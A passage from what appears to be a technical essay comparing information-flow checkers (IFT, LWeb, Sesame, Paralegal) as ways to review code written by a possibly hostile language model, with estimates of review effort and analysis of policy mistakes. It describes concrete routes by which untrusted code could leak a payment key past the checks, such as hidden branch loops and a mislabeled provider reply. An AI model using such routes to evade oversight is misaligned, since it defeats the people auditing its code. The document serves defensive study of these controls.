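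Part of the work may also grow more slowly than the code. The auditors spent about 9 minutes per app on the policy. If the invoice policy took no longer, and the rest of the work grew in proportion to the code, the total would be a little over 6 hours. The auditor would spend most of that time on about 450 branches and 57 declassifications, if the service had as many per line as the apps did. A hostile author could hide a "retry" loop behind any of those branches, and the auditor would have to recognize it.

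These hours do not include annotating the code. Five members of the project needed 26 hours to annotate the same 11 apps, and the invoice service would take about 55 hours at that pace. A language model could write the annotations, and the company would not have to trust it, because IFT checks them against the code and the policy.

### The same apps without the checker

None of the three studies timed an ordinary line-by-line inspection. The annotators' pace is a rough substitute, because they spent most of their time working out what unfamiliar code did. They covered about 360 lines an hour, while the auditors covered about 2,100. This suggests that reviewing with IFT takes roughly a sixth of the time needed to understand all the code.

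The real saving could be larger or smaller. The annotators also had to write annotations and clear every warning, which an inspector would not do. But they were not hunting for malware. If they found any, they declassified the flow and carried on, whereas someone looking for a hidden leak would probably read more slowly. Ernst and colleagues compare the annotators' pace with an industry average of 20 lines of delivered code a day, but that figure is for producing finished code, so it does not help estimate review speed.

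For two of the five batches in the malware trial, DARPA also hired a control team to judge the apps without IFT. The team was four doctoral students whose experience with Java and Android was similar to the researchers'. They used ordinary analysis tools and phone emulators.

| Batch | Team | Average time per app | Apps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Control team | 9.5 hours | 60% |
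| Third | Researchers with IFT | 42 minutes | 80% |
| Fifth | Control team | 2.3 hours | 63% |
| Fifth | Researchers with IFT | 1.25 hours | 75% |

The researchers were faster and more accurate than the control team in both batches. The control team took nearly 14 times as long in the third batch but less than twice as long in the fifth, so the trial does not support a single figure for the time saved. Some of the researchers' advantage may come from having built the tool themselves and from combining it with simple programs that search for suspicious code.

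Across all five batches, 79% of the apps were malicious, so a judge who called every app malicious without opening it would have been right 79% of the time. The mix in the third and fifth batches may have been different, but an accuracy score of 75% or 80% is still weak evidence that a team could tell good apps from bad ones. It is fair, though, to compare the scores of two teams that judged the same apps.

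The project's final report, the University of Washington's *Static Program Analysis for Reliable, Trusted Apps* (2017), repeats these times and scores. It also describes a way to analyze reflection and the messages between parts of an Android app. On ten real apps, this made the checker about 100 times more precise on average. Auditors should therefore see fewer false alarms, but the report gives no new auditing times to confirm this.

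The report also doesn't measure how long it takes to review an update. It predicts that this will be quick, because the new version can reuse most of the old policy, annotations and reasons for declassification. That is plausible when a programmer changes a few lines. For the invoice service, the time to review an update is the most important missing measurement, because each time a model rewrites all the code, an auditor could have 450 new branches to check.

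### Eighty lines and a framework

Parker and colleagues counted lines of code instead of measuring time. Their site hosts a contest in which teams write programs and then attack one another's. An older version of the site, with 7,367 lines, relied on hand-written permission checks, so a mistake anywhere could have leaked data and all of the code had to be trusted. The version built on LWeb has 11,529 lines, of which 80 call trusted functions, which log users in or declassify data. Moving the site to LWeb added only 151 lines.

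Eighty lines are 0.7% of the application, which Parker and colleagues round to 1%. The same share of the invoice service would be about 140 lines. A reviewer would have to read more than that, because a call to a trusted function seldom makes sense on its own. For example, the contest site lets people email their teammates without showing them the addresses. In simplified form, the code is:

```
for each address in team_addresses(team):
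    plain := declassify(address)
    send_email(plain, message)
```

Only the second line declassifies anything. To approve it, the reviewer must also read the third line and check that no other line shows `plain` to the sender. If each of the 140 lines needed ten lines of context, the reviewer would read 1,400 lines.

The count also leaves out the labels on the site's 40 database tables. A reviewer would have to read all of these labels, because LWeb enforces them as written, even if they are wrong.

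Parker and colleagues also give a figure that includes the LWeb framework's own 3,009 lines, which brings the trusted share of the code to 21%. That percentage does not apply to other programs, because the framework stays the same size whatever the company builds on it. For the invoice service, the 140 lines plus the framework would be 14% of the total, and nobody would have to reread the framework for a second service built on LWeb. The framework deserves a careful reading, because its early rules contained two leaks. Neither figure includes the underlying web software, the Haskell compiler or the database, which the company would also have to trust.

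### Regions that a reviewer signs

Sesame, which works with web applications written in Rust, puts protected data in containers that carry a policy. Ordinary code can store a container or pass it on but cannot look inside. Code that has to work on the contents goes into a marked region. Sesame then deals with the region in one of three ways:

- A static analysis tries to show that the region cannot leak its data. If it succeeds, the region runs normally, and its result goes back into a container.
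- If the analysis fails but the developer believes that the region leaks nothing, Sesame can run it in a sandbox with no access to files or the network.
- If the region is meant to send data out, or cannot run in the sandbox, it becomes a *critical region*, which a reviewer has to read and sign.

Suppose a homework site emails a student a copy of an answer, and the policy lets only the author, the instructor and certain discussion leaders see it. The developer states the recipient's address, and Sesame runs the critical region only if the policy allows that recipient. The reviewer doesn't need to know who may see the answer, but has to check that the code sends the email to the stated address and nowhere else. If the code sent it to a different address, the policy check would still pass, and only the reviewer could catch the error.

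The signature covers the region's code, the application functions it calls and the exact versions of the outside libraries it uses. If any of these changes, the signature becomes void, and Sesame will not build a release until somebody has reviewed the region again. Changes elsewhere in the program do not affect the signature. This would help a company whose code changes often, because it shows which regions need another review. It would help less if a model rewrote the whole service from scratch, since even renaming a variable can void a signature.

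Dak Albab and colleagues tried Sesame on four applications. In the next table, the number of lines to sign is the number of critical regions multiplied by their average length, which includes the application functions they call.

| Application | Lines | Lines to sign | Lines of policy code | Both, as a share of the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouChat, a chat service | 1,100 | 0 | 118 | 11% |
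| Voltron, a shared code editor for classes | 1,200 | 10 | 425 | 36% |
| WebSubmit, a homework site | 2,200 | 33 | 373 | 18% |
| Portfolio, a school admissions system | 6,700 | 336 | 305 | 10% |

Sesame's headline claim is that it automatically covers 95% of application code. That figure is for Portfolio, the worst of the four applications, where a person has to review the other 5%. At that rate, a reviewer would have to sign 1,000 lines of the invoice service, compared with 300 at WebSubmit's rate.

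False alarms cause some of this reading. The static analysis rejected all 18 regions that leaked data, but it also rejected 14 of the 80 that did not. Eight of these 14 could run in the sandbox. The other six, all in Portfolio, used an encryption library that does not work in the sandbox, so they became critical regions. Portfolio has 20 critical regions in total, and a different library might have avoided these six.

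The 5% also leaves out the policy code, which Sesame trusts completely. The four applications have about 1,220 lines of policy code, compared with 380 lines to sign. The amount of policy code depends on how complicated the rules are. Voltron is a small program, but it has several kinds of user with different rights, and more than a third of its code is policy code. The invoice service has simpler rules, so a few hundred lines might be enough. Reviewers must also consider the outside libraries that critical regions call, unless the company already keeps a list of approved ones. Sesame itself has another 12,000 lines.

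A more serious limit is that Sesame assumes honest developers. It relies on them to read data through its functions or to put data from other sources into a container themselves. If the invoice service opened the key file directly, it would get an unprotected key and could write it to the log without using a marked region. Sesame scrambles the memory addresses of protected data to keep libraries from printing the data by accident, but hostile code could unscramble the addresses.

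An adversary who replaced one unsigned line could therefore publish the payment key. A team looking for honest mistakes can skip the 95%. To skip that code when it may be hostile, the company would need another check that, outside a small trusted module, bans Rust's unsafe features and direct access to files and the network.

### Three estimates for the invoice service

| | App-store trial | LWeb | Sesame |
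|---|---|---|---|
| What the study measured | Auditors' time | Lines that call trusted functions | Lines in critical regions and the functions they call |
| Estimate for 20,000 lines | 10 hours | 140 lines | 1,000 lines |
| Trusted or reviewed, but not in the estimate | The checker's 3,731 lines and its annotations on 10,470 library functions | The labels, the code around each call, and the framework | The policy code, outside libraries, and the framework |
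| How the system treats most of the application code | As possibly hostile | As untrusted | As careless but honest |

The three estimates cannot be ranked because they measure different things in different programs. LWeb's figure is a seventh of Sesame's, but LWeb counts single calls, while Sesame counts whole regions, including their helper functions. Only the app-store figure includes time spent reading the policy. The apps ran on phones and had a handful of permitted flows each, while the contest site had to keep hundreds of teams from seeing one another's data.

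Only the app-store study measured how long people took to review the remaining material. The other two count the remaining lines, but don't measure how long they take to read or how often a reviewer would approve a leak in them. Sesame's guarantee assumes that its reviewers are careful, but Dak Albab and colleagues did not test whether they are. A 17-line critical region should be easier to judge than a 6,700-line program, but none of these studies tested this by planting a leak in a critical region.

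All three teams tested their own systems. The app-store trial was the most independent because outsiders wrote the Trojans, although the researchers ran the checker themselves. Parker and colleagues used their own contest site. Dak Albab and colleagues converted all four of their applications, including a chat service they had written for the purpose. Dak Albab's dissertation on the same project, *Practical Privacy via New Systems and Abstractions* (2025), repeats the review figures but adds no measurements of new applications.

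The control team's work is the closest any of the three studies came to comparing policy review with code review. A direct comparison would give some reviewers a program's policy and release points, give others the same program's code, and count the hours each group spent and the planted leaks it missed. None of the studies did this, and none used code written by a language model.

Code written by a model could raise or lower the figures. If it branched on customers' debts more often than the Android apps branched on sensitive data, the auditor would need more than 10 hours. But a model can also rewrite its code 450 times to satisfy the checker, which few human programmers would do. In the Haskell version of the invoice service, an auditor would have no branches on customers' debts to judge outside the trusted library.

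In that version, the reviewer reads the same small library however much code the model writes. The work depends mainly on how many different things the service must reveal and to whom, so it is risky to scale these estimates by program length.

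## Finding mistakes in policies and labels

Reading a page of policy instead of 20,000 lines of code helps only if mistakes are rarer or easier to find in the policy than in the code. If one of the invoice policy's ten lines is wrong, a perfect checker will enforce the mistake, and tests that compare the service with its policy will still pass.

### The case for reviewing the policy

A reviewer can compare each line of a ten-line policy with all the others, but can't do that with 20,000 lines of code. A policy also tends to change less often than the code. Adam and colleagues used Paralegal to check a policy on the database Atomic, and that policy never had to change in two and a half years of development. Over that time, developers changed code that the check covered in 66 of 936 working versions, and only two changes affected the markers. A person looking for the same bug by reading code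 would have had to review 66 changes.

People who don't program can also judge a policy if it uses their terms. For example, a billing manager who can't read Rust can say whether customers' names belong in a public log. Adam and colleagues first wrote policies from the source code, then switched to the applications' documentation and visible features, which gave them shorter and clearer policies. Two unrelated applications ended up with the same rule about deleting users' data, apart from the names of the markers.

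A single rule can also reveal many places where programmers forgot the same check. In Lemmy, a social network, nobody is supposed to post in a community that the moderators have deleted. Lemmy's developers had found five kinds of request that skipped the check for this, and Paralegal found 16 more.

These advantages depend on the policy language. Adam and colleagues wrote most of the same policies for CodeQL, a general code analysis tool, and judged that only 36% of the query components expressed policy. The rest picked out functions by name, described how libraries behave or built basic steps of the analysis. A reviewer would have to check those parts too, because a wrong name pattern can make a query miss a leak.

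### Why a short policy can still be wrong

A small mistake in a policy applies everywhere, whereas a forgotten check in ordinary code usually affects one function. If someone deletes the word "untrusted" from the line for customers' comments in the invoice policy, the policy will allow a comment to set the amount charged in any part of the service, including code not yet written.

The labels may also be much longer than the policy. Atomic needed markers in 4 places and Lemmy in 145. CaMeL has a separate policy function for each tool, and Girrens and Wang point out that its guarantees hold only if every function is correct and complete. Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules, which is plausible, though they give no data.

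Reviewers can also misunderstand what a program is meant to do. Adam and colleagues made this mistake with mCaptcha, a service that helps websites keep out bots. They read that website owners could opt in to gathering and sharing performance statistics, so they wrote a policy that allowed mCaptcha to store the statistics only with consent. The code failed the check, and the developers explained that mCaptcha always collected the statistics and needed consent only to share them. The policy for Atomic required a permission check before every change to a resource. Correct code violated this policy because Atomic sets default permissions on a new resource before it runs the check.

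Both mistakes were found because the policy was stricter than the program. If Adam and colleagues had written a policy that was too permissive, the code would have passed, and they would have had no reason to call the developers. Likewise, the invoice service produces an error message when a permission is missing but not when one is unnecessary.

### How often people get rules wrong

Most of the evidence comes from access rules, which control who may open or contact something, rather than from flow policies. In *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2010) checked 84 sets of firewall rules that companies used between 2003 and 2005 for 36 kinds of error, such as letting outside machines reach risky services. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that let some machines contact any destination using any service. The median rule set for one of the two firewall brands had only 79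 rules.

Complicated rule sets had more errors. Wool measured complexity for that brand by multiplying the number of rules by the number of network connections and adding the number of named network objects. His fitted formula is roughly

errors = 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

A small firewall with 10 rules, 2 connections and 80 named objects has a complexity of 100, so the formula predicts 6 of the 36 kinds of error. At a complexity of 1,000, it predicts 14.

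These companies had bought software to audit their firewalls, so their rules may have been worse than most. Wool also judged the rules by general good practice, so he may have counted some rules that companies wanted as errors, and he could not detect rules that were wrong only for a particular company.

Cloud access rules are hard to read because they combine wildcards with exceptions. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, give the example of a musician who wants to publish some songs and lyrics. Her policy allows everyone to read everything, then denies everyone access to everything except two groups of files. Readers must work through a double negative to see that the public can read only those two groups. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, describes what such a policy allows. In their user study, it raised accuracy in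 reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task, and 88% of participants preferred it to reading the raw policy.

Phone users do much worse. Around 2011, researchers asked 302 Android users three multiple-choice questions each about what app permissions allow. Eight users got all three right, and the average score was 21%. Only 12 of 109 correctly identified what "Full Internet access" permits. These were ordinary users with no training as reviewers, so their scores are weak evidence of how a security team would do. But the researchers themselves had wrongly assumed that an app needed a permission to access the photo library. They later discovered that any app could view and edit the photos without one.

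The closest evidence on people writing flow rules comes from Wang, Görz and colleagues (2025), in *Anota*. Anota is a testing tool for Python programs that reports when a program breaks rules written in its code. One kind of rule uses taint tracking:

```
TAINT(pwd, sanitization=[hash], Sink=[print])
```

This rule reports an error if the password reaches `print` without going through `hash`. Eleven people each annotated six unfamiliar applications, each with a known flaw. Their annotations caught the flaw in 55 of 66 attempts (83%). Seven of the 11 failures involved the same flaw, which a person could catch only by understanding how distant parts of the application worked together. On the other five applications, they succeeded in 51 of 55 attempts.

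Catching one known flaw is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the rules cover every leak, and only some of the rules concerned data flow. Participants also found it more practical to forbid particular bad actions than to list everything a program may do. But a list of forbidden actions protects only against the mistakes its writer thought of, so a policy for hostile code has to list what is allowed and block the rest. In separate interviews, all ten developers and security analysts said that an hour of annotation would be worthwhile for an important application, but they all named learning the annotation language as an obstacle.

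*Can Advanced Type Systems Be Usable?* (2020) found that programmers completed more tasks correctly in Obsidian than in Solidity, a common language for blockchain programs. Obsidian's types track who owns an asset, not what is secret, so this is another rough comparison. The paper also identified a risk in the features that let programmers weaken the compiler's checks. Declassification calls pose a similar risk in a flow-typed language.

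Lessons from access rules only partly apply to flow rules. The invoice policy has no wildcards or double negatives, so its writers should avoid many of the errors found in cloud policies. A reviewer can often judge an access rule by asking who may open one file, but flow rules can combine into a longer path, so two lines that are each reasonable may together allow a leak.

### One line that publishes the payment key

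Suppose the payment provider has started rejecting some charges, and the company wants its status log to show the provider's error messages. The invoice policy doesn't list the provider's replies as a source, so they get all three tags and cannot go to the log. A developer adds one line to the list of sources:

```
provider's reply               { }
```

The edit looks harmless. The reply comes from another company, and a typical message is "card expired". However, a payment request has a free-text reference field, and this provider repeats the reference in its reply. The unread code can now publish the key:

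```
1  k := read(payment_key)
2  send(provider, request(amount = 0, reference = k))
3  reply := receive(provider)
4  append(status_log, reply)
```

The checker follows every rule correctly. It accepts line 2 because the provider may receive the key. On line 3, the new policy gives the reply the label { }, so the checker treats line 4 as writing public data to a public log.

An analyzer can look for this mistake without examining any code. It draws an arrow from each source to each sink that may receive its data, then searches for a path from the payment key to the status log. At first it finds none, because the arrows all end at a sink. Somebody has to add the fact that data sent to the provider can come back in a reply. The analyzer then finds this path:

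payment key → provider → provider's reply → status log

A rule can catch such mistakes even when nobody has added that fact. If the program can send data to a place and receive data from it, the label on the received data must include every tag that the place accepts. The provider accepts {cust, key}, so the analyzer should reject a reply labeled { }. IFT's rule about files that a program can write and read back works on the same principle.

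### Comparing the old policy with the new one

The analyzer can also list every flow that the new policy allows and the old one didn't. The new policy has seven kinds of source and three open destinations (the provider, the amount to charge and the status log), so there are only 21 pairs to test.

| What the comparison includes | Flows that the edit adds |
|---|---|
| The labels in the policy | provider's reply → status log |
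| | provider's reply → provider |
| | provider's reply → amount to charge |
| The labels, and the fact that requests can come back in replies | all of the above |
| | payment key → status log |
| | customer name and amount owed → status log |
| | customer's comment → status log |
| | customer's comment → amount to charge |

The developer wanted only the first of these seven flows. The last appears because the new line lacks the word "untrusted", so a customer's comment that goes out in the reference field comes back as trusted data. A reviewer who saw only the added line could easily miss this, but would be unlikely to overlook "payment key → status log" in a list.

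The correct label for the reply is {cust, key}, untrusted. The error messages then need a release point, such as a trusted function that logs only "expired", "declined" or "other". The unread code could still leak the key by sending requests that the provider is sure to decline, so the key should stay in the gateway, where that code can't read it. The reviewer would also need to work out how much the three words could reveal about customers.

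Cloud policies with wildcards can allow an unlimited number of requests, so a program can't test them one by one. To compare two policies, Vatsa and colleagues turn each into a logical formula and use a solver to look for a request that only one of them allows. If no such request exists, the policies are equivalent. The PolicySummarizer tool then describes any difference as a compact pattern. A language model shortens the pattern, and the tool measures how closely the short version matches the exact one. If the match falls below a limit the user sets, the tool shows the exact version instead.

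The descriptions of differences had average similarity scores of 0.97 in one direction and 0.89 in the other, where 1 is a perfect match. These summaries are accurate enough to help a person understand a policy. For a security decision, the reviewer should ask for the exact version, because the summary could leave out a dangerous request.

### Listing the release points

Paralegal can check whether secret data reaches a sink only through approved release points. For the invoice service, a policy could use these two relations from its language:

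```
"key" goes to "log" only via "release"
"key" affects whether "log write" happens
```

The first has to be true and the second false. A policy writer who included only the first would miss the "retry" loop, because "goes to" covers only data flow, and the loop reveals the key through a branch. The rule's English wording is easy to read but doesn't show this gap.

A missing marker can also make a check pass. The invoice claim forbids a flow, so if the function that reads the key loses its marker, Paralegal has no starting point for its search, finds no path and reports no problem. Paralegal did report an error when Atomic's developers replaced a marked function with an unmarked one, because that policy required the program to reach a permission check and the marker for the check was missing. To catch missing markers, the company should also list how many places each marker matches and treat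 zero as a failure.

In LLMbda, the agent language from Garby and colleagues, a reviewer can list the endorsements by searching for `endorse`, as long as the search includes code that a model writes while the agent runs. Even a complete search would miss the edit to the invoice policy, because labeling the provider's reply { } has the same effect as declassifying it but doesn't use a `declassify` call. To find every release point, a reviewer also needs a list of labels that someone has loosened.

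### Policies that a language model drafts

A language model can turn a company's written rules into a policy in seconds, but measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the policy needs careful checking. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested how well a model could translate 372 rules from ordinary English into Rego, a language for access rules. A single prompt produced correct Rego for 15.3% of the rules. Splitting each rule into parts such as the person, the action and the condition, then checking and repairing the output with ordinary code, raised this to 50.3%.

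Models also have trouble with policies that already exist. Vatsa and colleagues gave several models 587 policies from Amazon's cloud service and asked them to predict whether each policy would allow each of 20 requests. Half of the requests should have been allowed, so guessing would score about 50%. The models that reason before answering scored between 59% and 68%.

In a second test, each model explained a policy in English and then, in a new conversation, rebuilt the policy from its own explanation. Grok 3 produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time. Claude did so 36% of the time, although its explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were very similar. Models that don't reason first did so 15% to 46% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the test shows why a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a policy is right. For example, a model asked to let developers read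 project files might allow access to `project-*` instead of `project-data/*`.

People can often recognize a wrong answer that they could not have ruled out in advance. The billing manager may never have thought to write "customers' comments must not change the amount charged", but would object on seeing that flow in a list. Vatsa and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe a paradox in which existing tools can compile an administrator's policy without a language model if it is completely specified, and there is nothing to check the model's version against if the specification is ambiguous.

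Asking the model to write its own tests is less reliable. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes both a policy and a plan for verifying it, and a solver checks one against the other. If the model misunderstands the request, it may make the same mistake in both, and the solver will approve the policy. AutoCedar's evaluation therefore includes 200 cases in which the correct policy is known. For each case, an ordinary compiler produces the correct policy from a precise specification, and a language model rewrites that specification as an English request. Testers can then compare the policy AutoCedar writes from the request with the correct one.

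The invoice company could test a model the same way before letting it draft flow policies. Each real draft would then need a solver to list the flows it adds, an engineer who knows that the provider repeats the reference field, and someone from billing who knows which of those flows the company wants.
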